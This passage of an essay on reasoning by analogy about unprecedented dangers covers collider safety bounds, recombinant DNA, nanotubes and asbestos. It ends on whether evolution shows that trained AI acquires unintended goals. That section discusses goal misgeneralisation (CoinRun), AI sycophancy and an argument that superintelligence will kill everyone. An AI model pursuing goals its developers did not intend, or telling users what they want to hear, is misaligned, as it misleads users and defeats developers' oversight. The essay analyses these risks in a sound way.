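Newer AI forecasters can give past records too much weight or too little. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, tested AI agents on 1,417 questions about late 2025. Human experts then examined 130 of the weakest forecasts by the best single agent and found serious errors of reasoning in 24. A recurrent error was projecting a base rate forward even though something had disrupted the process that produced it. In other cases the agent neglected a useful record. For example, it gave a 72 per cent chance that a Nigerian university union would hold a long strike, largely because the union's president had threatened one. The strike did not happen. A more accurate forecasting system had given 30 per cent, partly because the union usually allowed the government several weeks' grace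 after suspending a warning strike.

News about the particular case can also improve a forecast. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 12 AI models forecast the same events on several successive dates. The forecasts of models that could search the news improved most when more new evidence had appeared.

### From recurring events to unprecedented ones

All these tests concern kinds of event that happen often, such as strikes, takeovers, investments and film releases. Researchers can score a forecast only once the outcome is known, so they have no comparable test of forecasts about dangers that have never occurred. *The Outside View's Domain* mocks the idea that the findings apply everywhere. In its imagined dialogue, Plato argues that because waking and sleeping come from each other, life must come from death as death comes from life. When his companion objects that these are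 different things, Plato answers that research has shown that comparison with similar cases predicts better than attention to differences, but that research gives no reason to put sleep and death in the same class.

Unprecedented events often have familiar parts, however. McKinsey Quarterly claims that even ground-breaking inventions have a reference class, and gives the example of the music company EMI, which began selling a new medical scanner in the 1970s and lost the market to firms with established sales networks. Companies had often entered unfamiliar markets before, and EMI could have used their record to help judge its commercial prospects, though not whether the scanner would work.

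An assessor can break down the probability of a new harm in the same way. Suppose the dye will harm people only if regulators approve it and the shared part of its molecule damages hearing at the doses people eat. Past applications may show that regulators approve half of such dyes. If she could reasonably put the probability of damage, given approval, anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, the probability of harm is anywhere from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 20. A better record of approvals would hardly narrow that range.

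Small probabilities are also very hard to test. If a danger has a true chance of 1 in 1,000 and a forecaster says 1 in 100, her error adds only 0.000081 to her expected Brier score. The effect of the frequency instructions was more than a hundred times larger, and Schoenegger and colleagues still could not firmly establish it with 100 questions and four models.

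## How did analogies serve in judging earlier hazards?

In 1999, two groups of physicists published estimates of roughly one in a billion for the chance that a new particle collider would destroy the Earth. Nobody can check a probability that small against outcomes. The physicists derived their estimates by comparing the collider's collisions with those that had been happening in space for billions of years. The biologists who first planned to join genes from different species and the toxicologists who first studied carbon nanotubes also argued from analogy, but they had no comparable figure to start from.

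### Colliders and cosmic rays

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory near New York, was the first collider built for heavy ions (Dunlop and Fischer, *The many lives of RHIC*, 2026). It collided beams of gold nuclei at nearly the speed of light. Before it started, some people feared it might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that contains many strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. The physicist Frank Wilczek had compared strangelets to a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), he thought a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but the press raised more and more questions about the collider's safety.

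Brookhaven's director asked for a review. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, list four conditions for a disaster:

1. Strange matter is stable in bulk.
2. Very small lumps of it last long enough to come to rest in the surrounding matter.
3. A collision between heavy nuclei can make such a lump.
4. The stable form of the lump has a negative charge.

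A negatively charged strangelet would attract a nucleus, absorb it and become positive. It would then capture electrons until it was negative again, and repeat the process until it had consumed the planet. A positively charged one would surround itself with electrons and come to rest harmlessly in the wall of the building. Jaffe and colleagues thought all four conditions unlikely, especially the third, because these collisions are extremely hot and a strangelet would be cold and fragile.

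They could also argue by analogy from the Moon. Cosmic rays, which are fast nuclei from space, have been hitting the Moon for about 5 billion years, and it has no atmosphere to stop them. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that iron nuclei have struck iron nuclei in the lunar surface about 10²⁸ times at the energies reached by an older Brookhaven accelerator, and about 2 × 10²² times at RHIC's energy. RHIC's planners expected 2 × 10¹¹ collisions between gold nuclei in ten years. If any of the lunar collisions had produced a dangerous strangelet that came to rest, the Moon would have been destroyed.

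The generalisation linking cosmic-ray collisions to those at RHIC is that the same nuclei, colliding at the same energy, can produce the same things wherever they meet. It has strong independent support, since physicists rely on it whenever they compare results from different accelerators. Applying it takes care, because a cosmic ray needs about 200 times as much energy as a nucleus in one of RHIC's beams to produce an equivalent collision. Much of the cosmic ray's energy goes into carrying the products forward.

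That forward motion is also the critical difference between collisions on the Moon and those at RHIC. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, pointed out that when two equal beams meet head-on, the products can be nearly at rest. A strangelet made when a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus would fly off at almost the speed of light. Dar and colleagues estimated that a strangelet has a fair chance of surviving a collision with a nucleus only if it moves at less than about a tenth of the speed of light. The Moon might therefore have broken up every strangelet ever produced there, while RHIC's would drift intact into a magnet or a concrete wall. In that case the Moon's survival would be no evidence about RHIC's safety.

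### Two ways round the difference

Dar and colleagues answered their own objection by changing the source. Cosmic rays sometimes hit one another in space, and in a few of these collisions the two nuclei have nearly equal energies and opposite directions, as in a collider. Any strangelets would be slow, and would eventually be swept up with the gas that forms new stars. The calculation runs as follows, with p as the probability that a single RHIC collision makes a slow strangelet:

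1. Over 10 billion years, such collisions would have left about 10⁻⁴¹ × p strangelets in each cubic centimetre of the galaxy.
2. The gas that forms a star like the Sun fills about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres, so the star would contain about 10¹⁶ × p strangelets.
3. A typical galaxy has about 25 billion stars. If strangelets destroyed the contaminated ones over 10 billion years, about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p stars would blow up each year.
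4. A typical galaxy has fewer than five supernovae in a thousand years, and astronomers could hardly have overlooked another 2.5 of a completely new kind. So p must be less than about 10⁻¹⁹.

At 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, this puts the probability of a disaster below 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years.

Jaffe and colleagues kept the Moon as their source and tried to allow for its difference from RHIC. They saw no physical reason for strangelets to emerge only at rest relative to the colliding pair, and expected a few to be slow enough to survive on the Moon. To be cautious, they assumed that strangelets were a million times less likely to survive there than at RHIC. The bound is the number of collisions planned at RHIC divided by a millionth of the number on the Moon. For low-energy iron collisions, that is 2 × 10¹¹ / (10²⁸ × 10⁻⁶), or 2 × 10⁻¹¹. The table gives their results for different definitions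 of a collision like RHIC's, where "gold" includes all very heavy nuclei.

| Lunar collisions counted | Number in 5 billion years | Upper bound on the probability of disaster at RHIC |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, lower energy | 10²⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10²² | 10⁻⁵ |
| "Gold" on iron, lower energy | 10²³ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| "Gold" on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 1 (no bound at all) |

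The more closely the collisions resemble RHIC's, the fewer of them there are and the weaker the bound. This is the reference class problem again, and physicists had to settle it by asking what conditions produce strangelets. Jaffe and colleagues preferred the strongest bound because they believed that strangelets form more readily at lower energies and that iron is heavy enough to substitute for gold.

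Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, played devil's advocate and looked for ways the bounds could fail. If only collisions between two very heavy nuclei produce strangelets in any number, none of the lunar bounds holds, however fast the products move. The supernova bound could also fail if strangelets decay after a second, which would give them time to start consuming the Earth but not to reach a newborn star. It could fail too if strangelets drifting in space become harmless by absorbing hydrogen, which is most of what they would meet there. Kent concluded that no bound can come from data alone, and that we can trust a very small bound only if we are equally sure of the assumptions behind it.

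Jaffe and colleagues had conceded much of this, writing that a determined pessimist could make assumptions that left "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the danger. But they added that an assumption which removes a bound does not make strangelets more likely, and they relied mainly on the theoretical reasons for doubting the four conditions.

RHIC later provided a test of one assumption when its physicists collided copper nuclei, which are only slightly heavier than iron. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, report that the same simple model, which treats a collision as a furnace at a certain temperature, predicts the mix of particles from both copper and gold, and that the particles had at least as wide a range of speeds as Jaffe and colleagues had assumed. These results support using iron in place of gold, though only for particles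 that physicists can detect. Nobody has seen a strangelet, so physicists have not measured how its production depends on the nuclei.

RHIC shut down in February 2026 after more than 300 trillion collisions, according to WSHU's *Brookhaven National Laboratory's collider goes out with a bang* (2026). Those collisions caused no disaster in a quarter of a century, but far more collisions, 2 × 10²², had already occurred between iron nuclei on the Moon at the same energy. People could consult that larger natural record before switching the machine on.

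### What a bound leaves open

The figure of 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 50 million, is an upper bound on the chance that RHIC would destroy the Earth, not an estimate of that chance. If the chance were much larger, astronomers would probably have noticed the effects. The true chance could be zero, and it is zero according to the accepted theory.

Kent (2003) later asked, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, whether such a bound is reassuring by itself. He multiplied it by a world population of 6 billion to get 120 expected deaths. The bound of 10⁻⁵ gives 60,000. Kent thought that nobody would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The leader of CERN's panel called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the population, but Kent's calculation follows from treating each death as equally bad. It shows only that the bound alone does not establish that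 the danger was negligible.

Kent also found errors in how the physicists had described their results. Dar and colleagues wrote that their bound made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year adds up to 1 over 500 million years, so it doesn't rule out a high probability of destroying the Earth in that time. The first version of the Brookhaven review said that bounds of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, its writers removed the phrase, tightened their calculations and said that they were not trying to decide which risks are acceptable.

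A subtler weakness of the lunar figures is that the Moon's survival is not strong evidence against a risk as large as the bound itself. If the Moon has undergone N relevant collisions and each has a probability p of starting a disaster, the probability that it survives them all is about e⁻ᴺᵖ. Jaffe and colleagues set their bounds where Np equals 1, so a Moon exposed to a risk exactly at the bound would still have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving. Excluding a risk with 95 per cent confidence requires Np to be about 3, which triples each bound. That hardly matters for a bound of 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

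### Black holes and dense stars

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) traces how the safety argument about black holes changed after it lost its main premise. In 1999 physicists assured the public that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Jaffe and colleagues had calculated that gravity in RHIC's collisions would be too weak by a factor of about 10²². Two years later, theorists showed that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European laboratory CERN was building, might make tiny black holes if space has extra dimensions. CERN answered in a 2003 report that these would evaporate at once by Hawking radiation, the effect that physicists have tried to study in fluids. In 2004 a pioneer of evaporation theory questioned whether black holes always evaporate, and CERN commissioned new work.

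The obvious source for an analogy was again cosmic rays. Ellis and colleagues calculated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision have struck the Earth. The LHC was expected to produce about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of its two main detectors, so the Earth alone had already undergone about 100,000 times as many collisions as the LHC's whole programme would produce. But the difference in speed matters here too, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would move so fast that it might leave the Earth, whereas one made at the LHC might be slow enough to stay.

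In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), Giddings and Mangano supposed that the black holes do not evaporate and asked what would follow. The Earth would stop electrically charged ones up to about half the greatest mass the LHC could produce, and the Sun would stop heavier ones. Since the Earth and Sun still exist, charged black holes cause no difficulty. Neutral ones interact with matter almost entirely through gravity, so they could pass through both bodies. Giddings and Mangano therefore needed objects dense enough to stop them, and chose white dwarfs and neutron stars, the compact remains of dead stars. A white dwarf has roughly the mass of the Sun in a ball the size of a planet.

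How fast a trapped black hole would grow depends on the extra dimensions. In the theories that allow the LHC to make black holes, gravity is unusually strong at short range and returns to normal beyond a certain crossover distance. The greater this distance, the faster the growth. Giddings and Mangano took the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in a star, and reached two results:

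- If the crossover distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would need longer than the remaining life of the solar system to do the Earth any significant harm.
- If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have made black holes that destroyed white dwarfs long ago, but astronomers observe white dwarfs more than a billion years old.

The ranges overlap, so every crossover distance falls under at least one of the results. Neutron stars provide another check if either cosmic rays are not mostly heavy nuclei or high-energy neutrinos from space also make black holes.

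The argument requires only that the star and the Earth both contain matter on which a black hole's gravity acts, and that the star is better at trapping a black hole. Giddings and Mangano did not need to know what happens inside a black hole, because its growth depends on its pull at larger distances, where physicists have thoroughly tested the laws of motion. They gave no probability of disaster, but concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

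### The chance that the argument is wrong

Johnson objects that a calculated probability means little if it is much smaller than the chance of an error in the calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turn this objection into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not-A)P(not-A)

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, that one in a thousand arguments of this quality has a serious flaw, and that the probability of catastrophe is one in a thousand if this argument is flawed. The case where the argument is sound then contributes about 10⁻⁹ to the total probability, and the case where it is flawed contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁶. The total is about a thousand times the reported figure,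 and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

| P(X) if the argument is sound | Probability of a flaw | P(X) if it is flawed | Overall P(X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

Making the reported figure a million times smaller changes almost nothing, but adding a second argument helps a great deal if it is independent of the first and just as reliable. If each argument fails once in a thousand times, both fail together only once in a million. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for this reason. Giddings and Mangano's argument fails only if black holes do not evaporate, can still lose their charge, and somehow do not destroy white dwarfs.

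A flaw rate of one in a thousand is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also count about 30 steps in the paper by Dar and colleagues, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3 per cent chance of at least one error. Experts make such errors even when the stakes are high. In 1954 American weapons designers expected their Castle Bravo bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had left a reaction involving one form of lithium out of their calculations.

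In the collider debate, some physicists feared that a collision could make the vacuum of space collapse into a different state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Jaffe and colleagues updated a calculation from 1983 and found that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had occurred in the part of the universe that could have affected us. They put the probability of such a collapse at RHIC below 2 × 10⁻³⁶. But survivors would find no collapse in their past even if collapses were common, like the survivors on the inhabited planets in the previous section. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out this problem in 2005, when RHIC had already been running for five years. Their limit, for accelerator disasters in general, was 10⁻¹² a year. The danger was still remote, but the earlier argument had justified far less confidence than a limit of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ implies.

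P(X|not-A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, is much harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues calculate that if society would tolerate an expected 1,000 deaths from the LHC, and one safety argument in 10,000 is flawed, P(X|not-A) has to be below 0.15 per cent. They consider it bold to assume a figure that low without a substantial argument.

There is such an argument, at least for strangelets. If the cosmic-ray argument were mistaken, we would return to what we believed before considering the evidence from the Moon, and physicists already had reasons to doubt each of the four conditions. If each had a 1 in 20 chance of being true, independently of the others, P(X|not-A) would be about 0.0006 per cent. The weak point is the assumption of independence. Kent notes that the theoretical arguments and the cosmic-ray bounds share some assumptions, so one misunderstanding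 about nuclear matter could undermine both.

The formula does not make every action look dangerous. Ord and colleagues consider someone who worries that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. Nobody can prove that it won't, but there is no plausible mechanism, and the world seems just as likely to end because she holds on to it. A flaw in a safety argument matters when there was a serious possibility of harm for the argument to rule out.

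### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one species and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Colleagues objected that the bacterium lives in people, so he put the experiment off. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* that asked researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

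The analogies drew on known hazards. Tumour viruses cause cancer in animals, gut bacteria spread from person to person, and bacteria pass genes for antibiotic resistance to one another. The analogies depended on the generalisation that a gene can keep its effect when it moves to a new host. Biologists had good evidence for this from bacteria, but hardly any about what animal genes would do in bacteria. The letter said that its concern rested on a judgement of potential rather than demonstrated risk. It argued that there was a serious possibility of harm but gave no probability.

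About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume the work. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead under precautions matched to the suspected danger, and that a few, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous organisms, should wait. They also proposed using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in 1976.

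Critics of the rules stressed that the laboratory bacterium differed from its wild relatives. Researchers mostly used a strain called K-12, which had been growing in laboratories since 1922 and had lost much of its ability to live in the human gut. When volunteers swallowed K-12, it usually disappeared from their bodies within days. This difference was critical if the feared epidemic depended on a bacterium that could colonise people. Specialists in gut infections who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that adding foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn K-12 into an epidemic germ. In the same year, biologists discovered that most animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot edit out, so a bacterium given such a gene would usually fail to make a working protein from it.

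Mark Israel, Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues tested the fear about tumour viruses more directly. Working in a maximum-security laboratory, they used polyoma, a virus that infects mice easily and can give them tumours. They put the virus's complete DNA into weakened K-12 bacteria, then fed the bacteria to mice or injected the mice with them. If any virus had escaped and multiplied, the mice would have produced antibodies to it. In 1979 the team reported that live bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA in a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, had infected none of the mice. When the researchers instead used a virus that infects bacteria to carry two joined copies, injections infected some mice, though far less readily than polyoma itself.

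The experiment therefore showed that the route was possible under special conditions and very inefficient. It did not give a probability of harm to people. If none of 30 mice were infected, for example, one could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the infection rate was below about 10 per cent. Conclusions about other viruses in people also depended on an analogy with polyoma in mice. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon asked in *Nature* that year whether such experiments had assessed all the risks. A bacterium that makes a toxin or a hormone could do harm without releasing any virus.

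The National Institutes of Health had begun relaxing its guidelines in January 1979 and relaxed them further over the next few years, until most work with K-12 needed only ordinary laboratory care. No single result justified this, but officials could point to the weakness of K-12, the interruptions in animal genes, the polyoma experiments and the growing number of laboratories that had worked with recombinant bacteria without incident. The danger became less credible as biologists learned how the bacteria and genes behaved, although nobody could have said exactly how much less probable it had become.

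### Carbon nanotubes and asbestos

Carbon nanotubes are hollow cylinders of carbon, usually between a few millionths and a few tens of millionths of a millimetre across, but sometimes thousands of times as long. They are strong and light and conduct electricity well, and manufacturers use them in batteries and plastics. Some look like asbestos under a microscope, and in 1998 *Science* published a news article on whether they might be the next asbestos.

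The resemblance mattered mainly because toxicologists knew a good deal about why asbestos is dangerous. To be dangerous in the same way, a fibre has to be thin enough to reach the deepest parts of the lung, too long for the scavenger cells there to swallow, and durable enough to stay for years. A scavenger cell cannot close around a fibre longer than itself, and when it tries, it releases substances that inflame the surrounding tissue. The inflammation can eventually lead to scarring and cancer, including mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that typically appears decades after exposure.

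This account is the linking generalisation, and evidence from several materials supported it. In 1986 John Davis and colleagues reported that long fibres of amosite, a type of asbestos, scarred the lungs of rats and gave about a third of them tumours, while amosite ground into short fibres caused no scarring. Many glass fibres are long enough to do damage but dissolve in the lung, and they have proved much less harmful than asbestos. Toxicologists had better grounds than Schaumann had in 1934 because they knew which features mattered, but they did not know whether carbon tubes would behave like mineral fibres.

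Nanotubes also differed from asbestos in ways that might be critical. Many are short, or so flexible that they tangle into balls that a scavenger cell can swallow. In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues tested whether this matters by injecting 50 micrograms of material into the abdominal cavities of mice. The abdominal cavity has the same kind of lining as the chest. They looked for inflammation after 24 hours and for granulomas, small clumps of inflamed tissue, after seven days.

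| Material injected | Result |
|---|---|
| Long amosite asbestos | Inflammation and granulomas |
| Short amosite asbestos | Little or no effect |
| Two samples with long nanotubes | Inflammation and granulomas |
| Two samples of short or tangled nanotubes | Little or no effect |
| Carbon black (compact carbon particles) | Little or no effect |

The comparison separates the effect of fibre length from that of chemistry. Long fibres caused damage whether they were made of asbestos or carbon, and short ones did not. The experiment thus supported the generalisation linking nanotubes to asbestos, but showed that it probably applies only to long nanotubes. It was therefore too broad to conclude that nanotubes in general are like asbestos, or that they are unlike it.

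The study by Poland and colleagues was a small pilot that lasted a week, so it could not show whether the mice would have developed cancer. It also bypassed the lungs, so the team did not know whether people would inhale enough long nanotubes for a harmful number to reach the lining of the chest. In the same year, a Japanese team led by Atsuya Takagi reported mesothelioma in most of the mice it injected with long nanotubes. But these mice had a genetic defect that makes them prone to cancer, and the dose was 3 milligrams, 60 times Poland's. When Takagi's team later tried smaller doses, 3 micrograms still produced mesothelioma in 5 of 20 such mice.

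In 2016 Tatsuya Kasai and colleagues reported that rats that inhaled MWCNT-7, a long, rigid type of carbon nanotube, for two years developed more lung cancer than unexposed rats. They did not develop mesothelioma of the chest lining. Cancer was a possible outcome, as the analogy with asbestos had suggested, but the nanotubes did not produce every effect of asbestos in these rats.

In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified MWCNT-7 as "possibly carcinogenic to humans" (Group 2B). It placed all other carbon nanotubes in Group 3, for substances it cannot classify on the available evidence. In 2022 the European Chemicals Agency's risk committee recommended a stronger label, "presumed" human carcinogen, for multi-walled tubes above a certain length and thickness. These categories grade the evidence that a substance can cause cancer.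 They do not measure how many people will get it, which also depends on how much they inhale.

Estimates of that kind came from animal studies. In 2013 the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommended that workers breathe no more than 1 microgram of nanotubes per cubic metre of air. It used the doses that had inflamed or scarred the lungs of rats and mice to calculate that a working lifetime at this level might cause early lung damage in 0.5 to 16 per cent of workers. The comparison with asbestos had given researchers a reason to do the studies, but the figures came from the measured doses and responses and from a further analogy between rodents and people.

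### Why only the collider argument began with a bound

All three arguments relied on a linking generalisation, but the physicists understood theirs best. They had tested the laws of collisions for decades and could calculate how a difference in speed would affect the result. When Dar and colleagues found that the Moon might be a poor source for the analogy, they could work out which natural collisions would be better. The biologists of 1974 did not know whether an animal gene would work in a bacterium, so they could not tell which natural events were equivalent to their experiments.

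The physicists also had an enormous number of trials, all harmless. If a harm has not occurred in n independent trials, we can be 95 per cent confident that its probability is no more than about 3/n per trial. Showing that a risk is below one in a million therefore takes about 3 million trials, and showing that it is below 10⁻¹⁹ takes about 3 × 10¹⁹. No laboratory could run that many experiments on mice, but cosmic-ray collisions had provided the equivalent before colliders existed.

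Bernard Davis, a microbiologist at Harvard, made a similar argument about recombinant DNA in the 1970s. Gut bacteria are constantly exposed to DNA from dead human cells, and he reasoned that they must sometimes have taken it up over millions of years without causing epidemics. This may well have happened a huge number of times, but nobody could count them, and bacteria seldom acquire an intact tumour virus attached to a plasmid that will copy it. Davis's argument therefore gave biologists a reason to think the danger was small, but no estimate of its size.

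Toxicologists compared nanotubes with asbestos, which was known to harm people. Among American and Canadian insulation workers whom Irving Selikoff and colleagues followed from 1967 to 1976, about 8 per cent of deaths were from mesothelioma. That figure depended on how much asbestos the workers had breathed and what kinds, so it could not be applied to people handling a different fibre in unknown amounts. The record did show that inhaled fibres can cause mesothelioma, and what was known about fibre length made harm from some nanotubes a serious possibility. Toxicologists could not bound the probability as the physicists had, because no large population had breathed nanotubes for decades and stayed well.

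## What does human evolution show about the goals of trained AI?

When toxicologists compared nanotubes with asbestos, they already knew much about why asbestos is dangerous. Nobody has a comparable account of how training gives an AI its goals, so some researchers argue from evolution, the process that gave people theirs. Natural selection favoured genes that left many copies of themselves, yet it produced people who use contraception and sweeten coffee with sucralose, which has almost no calories. By analogy, a company that trains an AI for one aim may end up with an AI that pursues another.

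Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of its genes an organism passes on, through its own offspring and those of relatives it helps. Hardly anyone tries to maximise it. A man who did would be eager to donate to sperm banks, and most men are not. Selection instead gave people drives, such as desires for sex and sweet food, that led their ancestors to have surviving children. People can now use contraception and sweeteners to satisfy these drives without having children or taking in calories.

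The AIs at issue here are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train a network by gradient descent. A computer scores the network's output on examples, calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the score, and adjusts every parameter slightly to improve the score. After enough repetitions the network does well on the examples, but nobody has written its goals into the program. It may have acquired drives that only happened to accompany high scores in training, and if it later gains new options, it may satisfy those drives in ways its developers never wanted. Researchers call a mismatch between an AI's goals and its developers' intentions misalignment.

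In Hesse's layout, the analogy looks like this:

| Human evolution (source) | Training an AI (target) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Small inherited changes spread if they raise reproductive success | Small changes to the parameters raise a score | Positive |
| Selection depends on what organisms do, whatever their motives | The score depends on the network's output, whatever its goals | Positive |
| Selection changes a genome, which guides how a brain grows and learns | Gradient descent changes the network itself | Negative |
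| Nobody oversees the process | Developers choose the examples, test the results and retrain | Negative |
| Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness | A network trained on human writing can represent its developers' aims | Negative |
| People came to live in a very different world | Later AIs may have powers they lacked in training | Neutral |
| People's drives came apart from what selection had favoured | Not known for later, more capable AIs | Neutral (the feature inferred) |

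### What one case can show

Human evolution shows that a process can select hard for a result and still produce a mind that doesn't want that result. Something similar happened when AI researchers trained software agents to reach a coin in a video game called CoinRun. During training, the coin always lay at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents often ran past it to the end.

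Almost nobody now disputes that a trained system's goals can differ from what its trainers reward. In an online debate about evolution, one participant distinguished this possibility from two stronger claims. The first is that the two can never match, which is false, since at least a few people do want as many descendants as possible. The second is that a trained system will fail catastrophically with some particular probability unless its developers take special care. The participant declined to give a probability without knowing more about the learning algorithm.

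Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for more than two decades, has called evolution "the only case we know about". We can learn little from a single case about how often AI training produces unintended goals unless we know how closely that case resembles AI training. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI training produces unintended goals 90 per cent of the time and that it does so 10 per cent of the time. If evolution counts as a randomly chosen AI training process, its result raises her credence in the higher rate from 50 to 90 per cent.

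Now suppose she gives only a 20 per cent chance that evolution and gradient descent are alike enough for one to be informative about the other. If they are not, she thinks there was an even chance that people would end up with goals of their own. The probability that people would end up with such goals is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58 if unintended goals are usual in AI, and 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.42 if they are rare. Her credence that they are usual rises only to 58 per cent. As with fluids and black holes, the result depends mostly on the assumed link.

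Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, gives a reason to think even this is too much. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), he points out that none of our distant ancestors had the idea of inclusive genetic fitness, so none of them could value it, and selection cannot favour a trait that nobody has. If evolution was bound to produce people with other goals, we would observe the same result whether unintended goals are usual or rare in AI, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A network trained on human writing does encounter the idea of doing what people want, so it does not face this obstacle, though it could understand the idea without adopting it as a goal.

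### Did evolution fail?

People disagree even about whether human goals diverged from what evolution selected for, as the analogy assumes. Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, argues that human intelligence has been a huge success in evolutionary terms, since there are now billions of people. If clever species often lost interest in reproducing, he would expect to find traces of them, such as ruined cities built by ancient relatives of the elephant. The lack of ruins is weak evidence, however, because we would also find none if only one species had ever become clever enough to build cities.

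Sucralose is a doubtful example too. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* includes the objection that overeating sugar damages health and fertility, so a calorie-free sweetener brings people closer to what selection favours. Contraception is a better example, because women in more than half of all countries now have too few children to keep the population steady without immigration.

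Evolution has no aims, so anyone who says it succeeded or failed has to choose a measure. If people one day moved their minds into computers, there would be no copies of their DNA molecules, but there might be very many copies of the information in those molecules. History so far is consistent with both measures. It also does not show what people will do with greater powers, which is what matters most to those who fear powerful AI.

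### One premise in a longer argument

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use the analogy in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if anyone uses methods like today's to build a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost every mental task, it will kill everyone. They think that training an AI to succeed also makes it want things. One of their examples, reported in Lawfare, is a chess engine that protects its queen because doing so reliably helps it win. They make an extreme claim about how unlikely alignment is, as they expect a mature AI's preferences to be "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

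The philosopher William MacAskill accepts the analogy as an illustration that an AI in new circumstances will not automatically do what its developers trained it to do. He rejects it as a guide to how hard alignment is, because developers have tools that evolution lacked. They can test an AI in a wide range of situations, including ones designed to make it misbehave, and can partly inspect its internal workings. They can also shape its behaviour in detail and train away any general desire for power. MacAskill has put the risk of an AI catastrophe at roughly 1 to 10 per cent. He and Yudkowsky agree about what evolution shows to be possible, so something else must explain why their estimates differ.

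Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, replies that MacAskill has misstated the book's argument. On Gillen's reading it runs roughly as follows:

1. Training shapes an AI's preferences in complicated ways that engineers do not understand well.
2. Some of these complications are hard to spot, and some are hard to fix.
3. Some appear only after the AI has learned and deliberated for a long time, changed itself, or built other AIs.
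4. Engineers therefore cannot realistically remove them all with anything like present knowledge.

Evolution supports only the first step, which examples from existing AI also support. Gillen is right that listing differences between developers and evolution does not refute that step. But MacAskill's tools are ways to spot and fix complications, so they bear on the second step. Gillen acknowledges that the chapter presenting the analogy gives a few examples of complications that are hard to spot, and no support for the claim that they are hard to fix. On this reading, the analogy is sound but supports a modest conclusion, and the near-certainty depends on premises that need separate evidence.

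In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Harms answers a philosophy blogger who asked what in an AI corresponds to people's liking for sex. He suggests behaviours that go along with good results in training but would make bad ultimate goals, such as politeness, solving mathematical problems and telling users what they want to hear. He agrees that developers' foresight is a real advantage over evolution. But nothing in our ancestors' lives prepared people for condoms, and Harms doubts that developers can prepare an AI for technologies nobody has invented. He imagines, for example, a digital copy of a person that alters itself until all it wants to do is accounting, and he thinks almost no training data would teach an AI how to treat such a being.

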